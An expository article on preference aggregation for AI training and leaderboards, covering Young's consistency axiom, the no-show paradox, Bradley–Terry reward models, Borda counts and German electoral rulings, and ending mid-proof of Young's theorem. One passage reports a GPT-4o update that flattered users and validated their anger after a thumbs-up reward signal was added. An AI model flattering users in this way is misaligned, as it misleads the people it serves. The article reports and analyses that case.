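# Combining preferences from changing pools of annotators and users: Young's consistency axiom and the no-show paradox

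## How AI systems combine preferences, and how the pool of raters changes

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into a single result, as elections do with ballots. Developers of AI systems show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and combine the answers to train a language model or rank competing models. The pool of people giving these answers changes constantly as companies hire annotators and let them go, users start or stop pressing feedback buttons, and developers merge data from separate countries into one training set.

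Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has two conditions that are relevant when the pool of raters changes. Young's consistency axiom, named after the economist H. Peyton Young, requires that if two separate groups would choose the same option, the combined group chooses it too. The participation axiom requires that nobody get a worse outcome by taking part than by staying away. A violation of this axiom is called a no-show paradox.

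A *rater* is anyone whose preferences enter an AI system, whether a paid annotator or a user. A *pool* is the set of raters whose data the developer uses at a given time (voting theorists say "electorate"). A *profile* is the record of the preferences of every rater in a pool. A *rule* is any procedure that turns a profile into an outcome, which may be a winner, a ranking, a lottery or a function that scores responses.

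### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how people compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a *reward model* to their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well under the reward model. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down in general what makes an answer good. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

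A reward model is a function, typically a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. To fit it, the developer needs an assumption about how such numbers relate to people's choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x)$ is the score of response $x$, the chance that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

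The chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

Fitting means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, $\log(1 + e^{-(r(w) - r(l))})$, where $r(w)$ is the score of the response the rater chose and $r(l)$ is the score of the one they rejected. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and grows as it falls. The developer adjusts the network to minimize the sum of the penalties. This sum doesn't depend on who made each comparison, and a rater who makes a thousand comparisons contributes a thousand terms. Halpern,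 Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When raters really disagree, fitting in effect combines their choices by a voting rule that nobody explicitly picked.

In the last step the developer trains the language model, which in this context goes by the name of *policy*: for a given prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Training raises the average reward of those responses, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For one prompt, the ideal solution has a short form:

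$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(x)\, e^{\beta r(x)}.$$

Training raises or lowers each response's old probability according to its reward, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward affects the change. Halpern and colleagues warn that when $\beta$ is large, a small difference in reward can shift a lot of probability, so a seemingly minor error in the reward model may have a large effect.

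### The same data on leaderboards

People also use comparisons to rank finished models. The best-known case is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and then votes for one, declares a tie or says that both answers are bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, and only votes on anonymous models count. The formula is the one above, except that each score belongs to a model instead of a single response.

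Leaderboards rescale the scores to make them easier to read. In *RSI Arena* (2026), whose ratings follow Arena's method, a lead of 100 points means that voters should pick the higher-rated model 64% of the time when the two answers are equally long and similarly formatted. That lead corresponds to a difference of about 0.58 between the scores in the formula.

Giving each model a single score is a strong assumption, because the scores then fix how often any model should beat any other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the misfit seems to matter more for head-to-head odds than for ranks.

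Arena also trains a reward model on its votes and uses the scores to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. For models released after April 2026, this ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. A leaderboard vote is therefore much the same as a training comparison, and a change in the pool can affect either use.

### Five raters and three responses

The rest of the voting vocabulary is easiest to see on a small profile. Suppose five raters each rank three responses to one prompt.

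| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

The *margin* of one response over another is the number of raters who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. A's margin over B is 3 − 2 = 1, and its margin over C is also 1. All five raters prefer B to C, so B's margin over C is 5. A *Condorcet winner* is an option with a positive margin over every other option, so A is the Condorcet winner here.

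A *scoring rule* gives points for each position in a rater's ranking and selects the option with the highest total. With one point for first place and none for the others (plurality voting), A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 0. The *Borda count* is the scoring rule whose points fall by one for each lower position, so with three options it gives 2, 1 and 0:

- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
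- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

B wins the Borda count even though a majority prefers A, because two raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count favors broadly acceptable options.

The Bradley–Terry model sides with Borda. If each of the five raters compares all three pairs and C's score is set at zero, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, when in fact three raters out of five chose A. This is no accident of the example. Halpern and colleagues give a proof of the general result: if every response can take its own score and the developer draws both responses of each pair from the same distribution, Bradley–Terry scores put the responses in the order of their Borda scores. (Real data often have uneven assignment, where some pairs get many more comparisons than others, and then this need not hold.)

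In the small profile, raising $\beta$ also makes the trained policy produce B more often, even though three of the five raters prefer A to B. From a starting policy that gives the three responses equal probability, training with $\beta = 1$ yields B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With $\beta = 5$, B rises to 82%, A falls to 18% and C falls to almost zero.

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, and the choice of rule alone can then decide the outcome. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, majorities of the 23 voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, puts B first.

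### How preference learning differs from an election

Real preference data look very different from that table. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare elections with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), beginning with the options. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses to practically unlimited prompts, and raters see only a small sample of them.

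The ballots also differ from those in a textbook election, where every voter ranks every candidate. A rater compares only a few pairs, and nothing guarantees that any two raters see the same ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset for Meta (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). It has 233,319 comparisons, but only about 2,600 of its sets of responses have judgements from ten or more people. For most items, only a few people's choices are recorded, so there is no margin for the whole pool, and the reward model predicts the missing preferences.

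The responses raters see also limit the preferences they can express. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which responses they preferred, then compared the results with what 21 language models produce. The models' English responses matched the values of only 41% of the people. Someone can join the pool and rate carefully, but if their favourite kind of answer never appears, their ratings may not record that preference.

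Reward models also differ from elections in what they produce. An election picks one or a few winners, but a reward model has to score every response, including ones that no rater has seen. The equivalent in an election would be scoring candidates who have not yet stood. Halpern and colleagues add that what the model learns must also generalize to new prompts and to people outside the pool.

Social choice theorists judge a rule by which axioms it satisfies or how much welfare it can lose in the worst case, while machine-learning researchers mostly judge a reward model by how accurately it predicts judgements it was not trained on. High accuracy does not rule out violations of consistency or participation, because an average over many comparisons does not show whether a particular rater gained or lost by joining.

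### How the pool changes

Most large developers get their raters through vendors. Lambert describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly batches. Each batch adds comparisons to the profile, often from new raters. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of those batches. If a rater worked only in the first week, all of their comparisons may be discarded.

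When annotators leave, their past comparisons normally stay in the dataset unless the developer discards them. One reason to discard them is that, as Lambert notes, preference data work best when the responses come from the current family of models. Retiring an old dataset removes everyone who contributed only to it from the pool at once.

Developers also remove individual judgements. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset for NVIDIA using more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five judging each item. They kept the three judgements that agreed most with one another, and dropped the item if even those three differed widely. This is sensible if outliers are mistakes, but if they are sincere minority views, the filter removes dissenting judgements item by item, and whether a rater's judgement counts depends on what the other raters think.

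Users join the pool of raters by volunteering feedback, and they can change a system quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It is hard to call this a no-show paradox, because several changes arrived together and users who tried the model in small trials before the launch seemed to like it. But the case does show that adding a new group can change how much the existing signals count.

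When a user withdraws feedback, their comparisons or ratings leave the profile. A reward model already fitted to that data will still reflect it until the developer refits the model.

Some datasets merge whole groups of raters. Community Alignment combines raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. HelpSteer3-Preference combines raters from two vendors, with Scale AI supplying those for general, scientific and coding tasks and Translated supplying those for multilingual tasks. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train their annotators differently, but say the multilingual prompts may simply have been easier. Any rule that counts the strength of a preference would give Scale AI's annotators more influence per person.

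On Arena, most of this happens at the same time. Angelopoulos reports in *$100M in eight months* that the site has more than 10 million visitors a month and has collected more than 82 million votes. Visitors can come and go and vote as often as they like. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters, so an outsider with those data cannot tell whether a hundred votes came from a hundred new raters or from one busy rater.

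The same people can also change their minds. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later arrivals were harsher from their first recorded vote. Relative judgements were much more stable, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Comparisons are therefore safer than thumbs-up ratings when pooling data from different years. The drift also complicates before-and-after checks on a pool, because both axioms take each rater's preferences as given, and an outcome can change even when nobody joins or leaves.

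### Two questions about a changing pool

Under some well-known voting rules, a rater can get a worse outcome by taking part, even when every rater is honest. Most people who give feedback presumably expect it to pull the system towards what they want, if only slightly, and Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, tells its voters that "participation is critical". In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat it as a basic guarantee for any AI system that accepts people's preferences that stating them must never lead to a worse outcome for the person who states them. They add that this guarantee is far from trivial.

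Suppose a developer fits one reward model to French raters and another to Brazilian raters, and both models score the same response highest. If the developer then merges the two datasets and fits a single model to them, will that response still score highest?

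## Stating the two requirements so that they can be tested

Let $R$ be the profile of the French raters and $R'$ the profile of the Brazilian raters. Nobody belongs to both pools, and both pools judge the same responses. Write $R + R'$ for the merged profile, and $f(R)$ for the set of outcomes that the rule $f$ selects from $R$. This set usually has one member, but it has more when outcomes tie. *Reinforcement*, the full form of Young's consistency axiom, is the condition

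$$\text{if } f(R) \cap f(R') \neq \emptyset, \text{ then } f(R + R') = f(R) \cap f(R').$$

If the two pools have any selected outcomes in common, the merged pool must select exactly those. *Population-consistency* is weaker:

$$f(R) \cap f(R') \subseteq f(R + R').$$

Population-consistency requires the merged pool to select every outcome that both pools select, but allows it to select others too. Suppose A and B tie among the French raters and the Brazilian raters select only A. Under reinforcement, the merged pool must select A alone, because the Brazilian raters have broken the tie. Under population-consistency, it may select A alone, A and B, or even A and C. The two conditions are equivalent for a rule that always selects exactly one outcome. Fitted reward models almost never give two responses the same score, so a tester who looks only at the top response can ignore the difference.

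Neither condition restricts what the merged pool selects when the separate pools have no selection in common. If the French raters select A and the Brazilian raters select B, the merged pool may select C. A merging test is therefore informative only on prompts where the separate pools share at least one selection.

Young's axiom is named after only one of the people who introduced it. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, trace the idea to independent work by Smith (1973), Young (1974), and Fine and Fine (1974). Smith, in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, was looking for the exact conditions under which a procedure is a point system. Young's 1975 characterization of scoring rules also relies on the axiom.

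Population-consistency implies that merging two pools with identical preferences must not remove a winner. As a simple first test, a developer can duplicate every record, refit the model and check whether the top response changes. A model trained with a fixed penalty on large scores may fail, because doubling the data halves the penalty's relative weight.

### Adding one rater

For participation, let $R$ be the profile without rater $i$ and $R + i$ the profile with them. The requirement is

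$$f(R + i) \succeq_i f(R),$$

where $\succeq_i$ means "rater $i$ likes at least as much as". A no-show paradox is a case where rater $i$ strictly prefers $f(R)$. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, credit Fishburn and Brams, who wrote about it in 1983, with first observing the paradox. Hofbauer (2019), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, begins the story ten years earlier, with Smith's work on what happens when a new voter ranks the current winner first.

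Two kinds of failure look especially bad, and voting theorists call them the strong no-show paradoxes. In one, a new rater ranks the current winner first and thereby makes it lose. In the other, a new rater ranks a losing option last and thereby makes it win. The conditions that exclude them are *positive involvement* and *negative involvement*, which Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria*, states as follows:

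- Positive involvement: if $x \in f(R)$ and the new rater ranks $x$ uniquely first, then $x \in f(R + i)$.
- Negative involvement: if $x \notin f(R)$ and the new rater ranks $x$ uniquely last, then $x \notin f(R + i)$.

With three options, strict rankings and a single winner, the two conditions together are equivalent to participation, since any change for the worse must either start from the rater's favourite or end at their last choice. With four options they are weaker than participation, because a rater who ranks A, B, C, D in that order can join and change the winner from B to C without violating either condition.

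The word "uniquely" matters for AI data because many interfaces let raters declare ties. If a rater ranks A and C joint first, and adding that ballot changes the winner from A to C, then A has lost despite a first-place ballot, but the rater is no worse off. A tester who allows ties should therefore check whether the rater is worse off, not whether the old winner still wins. Holliday thinks even positive involvement may be too strong, and suggests a more plausible minimum requirement, which is that adding a rater who ranks a winner $x$ first and a loser $y$ last must not make $x$ lose and $y$ win.

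Reinforcement gives part of this protection. A newcomer counts as a pool of one that selects their favourite. If the existing pool selects the same option, the merged pool must select it too, so the favourite cannot lose. But reinforcement does not imply participation. For example, an absurd scoring rule might give 3 points for first place, 0 for second and 2 for last. If four raters submit the rankings B > C > A, B > A > C, C > A > B and A > B > C, the totals are 5 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, so B wins. If a fifth rater joins with the ranking A > B > C, the totals become 8, 8 and 9, and C, the newcomer's last choice, wins. The rule still meets reinforcement, because the points of two pools add up. A developer who tests only how pools merge would therefore miss this failure.

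### Choices the tester has to make

These formulas don't specify what counts as an outcome, and that choice can decide whether a rule passes. Suppose the French pool ranks three responses A > B > C and the Brazilian pool ranks them A > C > B. If the outcome is a winner, both pools select A, so the merged pool must select A. If the outcome is a complete ranking, the pools have selected different outcomes, so consistency doesn't constrain the merged pool. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, showed that consistency, "suitably interpreted", is compatible with always putting a Condorcet winner first. Their interpretation treats the outcome as a ranking. If the outcome is a set of winners, consistency conflicts with always selecting the Condorcet winner, and Brandl and Brandt note that pools of at most nine voters are enough to show this with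 three options.

Reward functions and lotteries raise the opposite problem. Two separately fitted networks will never be the same function, and two trained policies will never give every response exactly the same probability, so consistency, taken literally, never applies. The tester has to compare something on which the pools can agree, such as the top response or which of two given responses scores higher.

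Another choice is whether one rater joins or several. If $k$ raters with identical preferences join together and the outcome becomes worse for them, then at least one of them would have made it worse for them had they joined one at a time. Adding a like-minded block is therefore a valid way to test for individual failures, and usually a more sensitive one, because a single rater among thousands seldom changes the outcome visibly.

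Groups with different preferences need a test of their own. Suppose rater 1 has the ranking C > A > B > D and rater 2 has D > A > B > C, and the outcomes are these:

| Who joins | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | A |
| Rater 1 only | C |
| Rater 2 only | D |
| Both | B |

Each rater does better by joining, whatever the other does. Yet both prefer A, the outcome if neither joins, to B, the outcome if both join. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a test that adds one rater at a time would not detect the problem.

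The tester must also decide what staying out means. The simplest version is to delete the rater's comparisons, which matches the axiom. But if a company buys a fixed number of comparisons, it replaces an annotator who declines the job, so a realistic test would substitute someone else's data on the same items. That test would measure the effect of who gets hired rather than whether the axiom holds.

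### When outcomes are hard to compare

A rater's ranking of single options does not settle how they compare tied sets. Hofbauer describes four ways of extending it. Under Kelly's, a set is better only if everything in it is better than everything in the other set. Fishburn's ignores comparisons among the shared options: whatever is only in the better set must beat the shared options and whatever is only in the worse set, and the shared options must beat whatever is only in the worse set. An optimist compares the best members of each set and a pessimist the worst. For a rater with the ranking A > B > C, they give different verdicts on the same changes:

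| Comparison | From {B} to {A, C} | From {A, B} to {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Fishburn | Not comparable | Worse |
| Optimist | Better | Equal |
| Pessimist | Worse | Worse |

So the same case can count as a no-show paradox for a pessimist and a success for an optimist. If a developer breaks ties with a known procedure, it is better to apply it first and then compare what raters actually get.

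For lotteries, including trained policies, the usual standard is *stochastic dominance*. Lottery $p$ is at least as good as $q$ for a rater if, for every option $x$, the chance of getting something the rater likes at least as much as $x$ is at least as high under $p$ as under $q$. Equivalently, $p$ gives at least as much expected utility as $q$ for every utility function that fits the rater's ranking.

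The policy in the earlier five-rater example passes this test when a sixth rater with the ranking A > B > C joins. With $\beta = 1$, the original policy gave A 38%, B 51% and C 11%. Suppose the sixth rater also compares all three pairs. A and B now have eight wins each and C has two, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A and B the same score. With C's score set to zero, that score is $\log 5$, about 1.61, and the new policy gives A and B 45% each and C 9%. The sixth rater's chance of getting A has risen from 38% to 45%, and their chance of getting A or B from 89% to 91%, so they are better off however much they like B relative to A and C.

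Often neither lottery dominates. Suppose that by joining, a rater with the same ranking would change the probabilities of A, B and C from 20%, 60% and 20% to 40%, 20% and 40%. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, the rater gains when B's utility is below 0.5 and loses when it is above 0.5, but the ranking doesn't show which is the case. This example passes one version of participation, because staying out is not clearly better. It fails a stronger version, which Hofbauer also studies, because joining is not clearly better either. A developer who tells users that feedback never hurts them needs the stronger version, or needs to know how strong the users' preferences are.

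### Versions for AI systems

Dai and Fleisig restate consistency in terms of a reward model's scores. They allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$, since tiny differences in reward may not matter. Let $f_V(a)$ be the score of response $a$ when the developer fits the model to the raters in $V$. For a fixed $a$, collect every response $a'$ such that

$$f_{V'}(a) - f_{V'}(a') > \varepsilon \quad \text{for every sufficiently large } V' \subseteq V.$$

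The rule is $(a, \varepsilon)$-consistent if $f_V(a) - f_V(a') > \varepsilon$ for all the responses collected. It is $\varepsilon$-consistent if this holds for every $a$, and consistent if it holds with $\varepsilon = 0$.

This definition needs some repair before anyone can test it. The whole pool $V$ is itself a large subset of $V$, so on a literal reading the condition can never fail. Excluding $V$ fixes that, but the premise remains very demanding, because every large subset must put $a$ clearly ahead of $a'$. Agreement between the French and Brazilian pools would not be enough, since some mixture of the two might disagree. For a planned merger, a two-pool version is more useful:

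$$\text{if } f_R(a) - f_R(a') > \varepsilon \text{ and } f_{R'}(a) - f_{R'}(a') > \varepsilon, \text{ then } f_{R+R'}(a) - f_{R+R'}(a') > \varepsilon.$$

On the Bradley–Terry scale, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ means ignoring any lead that implies less than a 62% chance of winning. A sensible $\varepsilon$ is also larger than the differences between two training runs on the same data. The tester should apply the formula to responses left out of training as well as to those the raters compared.

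Bachmann and colleagues define participation for a deployed system, which they treat as a black box. The system receives an input $X$, such as a user's question, along with the stated preferences $P_1, \dots, P_n$ of $n$ stakeholders, and returns an output. Participation requires, for every stakeholder $i$,

$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) \succeq_i^X f(X, P_1, \dots, P_{i-1}, P_{i+1}, \dots, P_n).$$

The left side is the output with $i$'s preferences, the right side is the output without them, and $i$ must like the left side at least as much. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on university courses, and the stakeholders include education authorities, parents' associations and the universities themselves. Stating its preferences should not leave a university with an answer it likes less.

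The relation $\succeq_i^X$ can be hard to determine, because $P_i$ may be only a set of comparisons or a sentence of instructions, from which a model has to infer which output $i$ would prefer. An apparent no-show paradox may be an error in that inference. It is safer to show the rater both outputs and ask which they prefer, at least for a sample of cases.

A system that ignores everyone's preferences passes all these tests, because if $f$ depends only on $X$, nobody can lose by joining and merging pools doesn't change the outcome. Participation and reinforcement therefore need to be paired with a requirement that preferences affect the outcome, such as choosing an option whenever every rater likes it best.

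### Should a developer insist on participation?

The practical argument concerns volunteers. Hofbauer opens by citing the voting theorist Hannu Nurmi, who asked why anyone should expect people to vote if they could get a better result by abstaining. The same question applies to a thumbs-down button. If the system has no-show paradoxes, some users who press the button are spending time making their own results worse.

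The no-show paradox probably won't keep raters away, because they can't foresee it without knowing the other raters' preferences, and paid annotators come for the money anyway. But German judges rejected a similar argument in defence of an electoral law.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act* (2008) describes the original case. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and one for a party list. If a party won more constituencies in a state than its list votes earned there, it could keep the extra seats. A party's seats were shared among its state lists according to their votes. Fewer list votes in such a state could therefore move a seat to the party's list in another state, while the party kept all its constituencies in the first. With about 19,500 fewer list votes in Hamburg, the Social Democrats could have had one more seat in parliament.

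The Court held that this "negative voting weight" violated the equality of elections. It accepted that a vote may count for nothing, as votes for a losing candidate do under majority voting, but ruled that a vote must not carry both a chance of helping the voter's party and a chance of harming it. A developer might also confuse these two cases. The Court also found a violation of direct elections, because voters could not tell which effect their vote would have. It still let the election stand, partly because the error affected only a few seats, and gave the legislature until June 2011 to repair the law.

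The repair failed because the new law set each state's number of seats by how many people voted there, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *New procedure for allocating delegates' seats in the German Bundestag unconstitutional* (2012) explains. Additional votes for a party could be too few to win it another seat but enough to bring their state one more. That seat might go to a rival or be taken from the same party in another state. The judges now addressed the defence that nobody can predict such effects, and answered that objectively arbitrary results are unacceptable even if they are unpredictable. They allowed exceptions only in rare, unavoidable cases, and pointed out that the legislature could use population or the number of eligible voters instead of turnout.

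The ruling does not bind anyone who trains a language model. It also concerns large blocks of votes for a party, so it is closer to positive involvement than to full participation. Still, it shows that the objection to negative weight holds even if nobody exploits it. Its allowance for rare cases also suits AI systems, where Bachmann and colleagues would count violations instead of requiring that there be none.

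A better objection, which the German case does not answer, is that a rater's judgement is sometimes evidence about a fact, and such evidence can properly count against the answer the rater picks. Suppose raters judge which of two answers to a sum is correct, and one rater is right only 30% of the time, independently of the others. When that rater picks $x$, a statistician should multiply the odds that $x$ is correct by 0.3/0.7, which lowers them. A rater who wanted $x$ to win would have done better to stay silent, and nobody should object to that. Participation makes sense where raters have a claim on the outcome because their preferences matter. Bachmann and colleagues point out a less innocent case, in which a system uses what people reveal about their preferences to pursue an objective that conflicts with their interests. Many preference datasets mix records of wishes with records of facts,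 so a developer should know which data are which before promising anything.

### Should a developer insist on reinforcement?

The case for reinforcement is that two pools with the same verdict have no disagreement to resolve when they are merged. If a rule changes the verdict, the result depends on how the developer happened to divide the raters. For example, the French and Brazilian teams could each approve the same response, but a product based on their combined ratings could give both countries a different one. Bachmann and colleagues are more cautious about consistency than about participation, and list consistency among the axioms whose importance depends on the application.

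They have reason to be cautious, because pooled evidence can justify overturning a verdict that two pools reached separately. Suppose a company keeps its current response $x$ unless a significance test at the usual 5% level shows that raters prefer a new response $y$. In each of two pools, 31 of 50 raters prefer $y$. If raters were equally divided, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 12%, so both pools keep $x$. In the merged pool, 62 of 100 prefer $y$, the corresponding probability is about 2%, and the company switches. This violates reinforcement but looks reasonable. It doesn't violate participation, since each new rater moves the test towards the response they prefer.

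The best reply is that both pools leaned towards $y$ but were too small for a conclusive result, so "keep $x$" did not express a preference for $x$. If the tester records the response with more support as the outcome, both pools select $y$ and so does the merged pool. The conflict arises when the tester applies a cautious decision rule to each pool and treats its default as a collective preference. Reinforcement is a reasonable requirement for the aggregation step, but not for every decision a company makes afterwards.

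Another objection is that the pools may agree for opposed reasons. Suppose two groups in a border dispute both favour the answer "follow the treaty", each believing that the treaty supports its own side. At least one group is wrong, and their agreement might end if they discussed the treaty with each other. A rule that receives only comparisons cannot distinguish this agreement from a sincere shared preference for treaties. The remedy is to collect reasons, or to let the groups talk and then ask them again. Their new answers would form a new profile, and reinforcement does not require a new profile to have the same outcome as the old one.

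Supporters of majority rule have a subtler version of the objection. Full rankings contain more than the winner, and two pools that both select A may rank the other options quite differently. When the pools are combined, an option C can beat every other option by a majority, even though it did not do so in either pool. People who think a Condorcet winner should always win will accept replacing A with C, while people who think agreement between the pools should be decisive will not. They disagree about what the data are for, and no test will settle that.

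Many reversals have a less respectable cause. Saari, in *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability*, explains voting paradoxes and Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in every group reverses in the combined data, by the same geometric argument. Suppose a company picks the model with the higher share of thumbs-up ratings:

| Raters | Model x | Model y |
|---|---|---|
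| French | 90 of 100 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Brazilian | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Merged | 390 of 1,100 (35%) | 820 of 1,100 (75%) |

Model x wins in both countries but loses heavily in the merged data, because model y got most of its ratings from the French, who in this example press thumbs-up more readily. Merging the data adds no information about which model is better. If the company trusted the merged figures, it would give both countries the model that each rated lower.

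## Adding up scores: the rules that meet both requirements

A reversal like the one in the thumbs-up table cannot happen when every rater scores every option and the rule selects the option with the highest total. Let $S(x)$ be the total for option $x$ in the French pool and $S'(x)$ its total in the Brazilian pool. If $x$ wins in both pools, then for every other option $y$

$$S(x) \ge S(y) \quad\text{and}\quad S'(x) \ge S'(y), \quad\text{so}\quad S(x) + S'(x) \ge S(y) + S'(y),$$

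and $x$ wins in the merged pool. If $y$ ties with $x$ there, both of the original inequalities must be equalities, so $y$ also won in each pool. Adding up scores therefore meets reinforcement in full, not just population-consistency.

Suppose the French pool is the five-rater profile from the first example, and we add four Brazilian raters. All nine rank three responses and rate each one from 1 to 5.

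| Raters | Ranking | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 French | A > B > C | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 French | B > C > A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 Brazilian | C > B > A | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 Brazilian | B > A > C | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The Borda totals and the mean ratings come out as follows.

| Pool | Borda: A, B, C | Mean rating: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| French | 6, 7, 2 | 3.8, 4.0, 2.4 |
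| Brazilian | 2, 6, 4 | 2.5, 4.5, 3.5 |
| Merged | 8, 13, 6 | 3.2, 4.2, 2.9 |

B wins in both groups and in the merged pool, although the French runner-up is A and the Brazilian runner-up is C. The means behave like totals here because each merged mean is five ninths of the French mean plus four ninths of the Brazilian one, with the same weights for all three responses. Means can be relied on to behave like totals only when every rater rates every option. In the thumbs-up table, the French supplied 9% of the ratings for model x and 91% of those for model y, so the weights differed between the models.

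When the outcome is the whole list of scores and not just the winner, *Settling the Score* (2023) defines reinforcement as the requirement that if two pools produce the same collective scores, the merged pool must produce those scores too. Means meet this requirement, but totals don't, because merging two pools with equal totals doubles them, even though the winner stays the same.

### Young's theorem

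Rules that add up scores give consistent results when groups are combined. In 1975, Young proved the more surprising converse, that hardly any other rules for selecting winners from rankings do. His theorem uses four conditions.

- Anonymity: the outcome depends on how many raters submit each ranking, not on who they are.
- Neutrality: relabelling the options relabels the outcome in the same way and changes nothing else.
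- Reinforcement, as already defined.
- Continuity: if enough copies of a pool $R$ merge with some fixed pool $R'$, the result selects only options that $R$ selects.

A rule meets all four conditions exactly when it is a scoring rule, which assigns fixed scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to the $m$ positions in a ranking. The theorem does not require first place to score higher than last place, and this omission matters for participation.

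Myerson (1995) uses this continuity condition in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*. He calls it the overwhelming-majority axiom because it prevents a tiny group from overturning a huge one, except to break a tie. Brandl and Brandt point out that Young's own condition was weaker.

### How the proof works

Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, presents Young's proof for rules that return a collective ranking, and Myerson proves a similar theorem for rules that select winners, both by restating the problem in geometric terms.

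By anonymity, a pool can be described by a list of how many times each ranking appears. Three options allow six rankings, so the French pool becomes $(3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0)$ if the first entry counts A > B > C and the fourth counts B > C > A. Merging two pools means adding their lists. Reinforcement implies that copying a pool any number of times doesn't change the outcome, so the outcome depends only on the proportions, and each pool can be represented as a point in a space of proportions.

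Now suppose $x$ wins at two of these points. By reinforcement, $x$ also wins when any number of copies of one pool merge with any number of copies of the other. The merged pools correspond to points on the line segment between the first two. The region where $x$ wins is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points (or at least all the points on it with rational coordinates).

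Next comes the boundary between the pools that select only $x$ and the pools that select only $y$. Suppose no flat boundary, or hyperplane, separated them. Then, as Myerson shows, one could find a collection of pools that each select $x$ alone and another collection that each select $y$ alone, such that both collections merge into exactly the same counts. Reinforcement would require this one merged pool to select $x$ alone and also $y$ alone, which is impossible. So a hyperplane exists. In algebra, it is a set of weights $w_{xy}(v)$, one for each ranking $v$, such that

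$$\sum_v n(v)\, w_{xy}(v) \ge 0 \text{ where only } x \text{ wins, and} \le 0 \text{ where only } y \text{ wins.}$$

Here $n(v)$ is the number of raters who submit $v$. This resembles adding up points, but the weights could still differ between pairs of options and depend on the whole ranking.

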